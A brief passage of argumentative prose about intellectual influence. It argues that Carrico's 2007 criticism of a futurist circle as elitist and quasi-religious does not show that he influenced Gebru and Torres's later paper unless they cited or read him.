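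The test for influence applies to critics as well. Carrico was already calling this circle elitist, quasi-religious and useful to the powerful in 2007, long before Gebru and Torres published their paper. Unless they cite him or say they had read him, this doesn't show that he influenced them.
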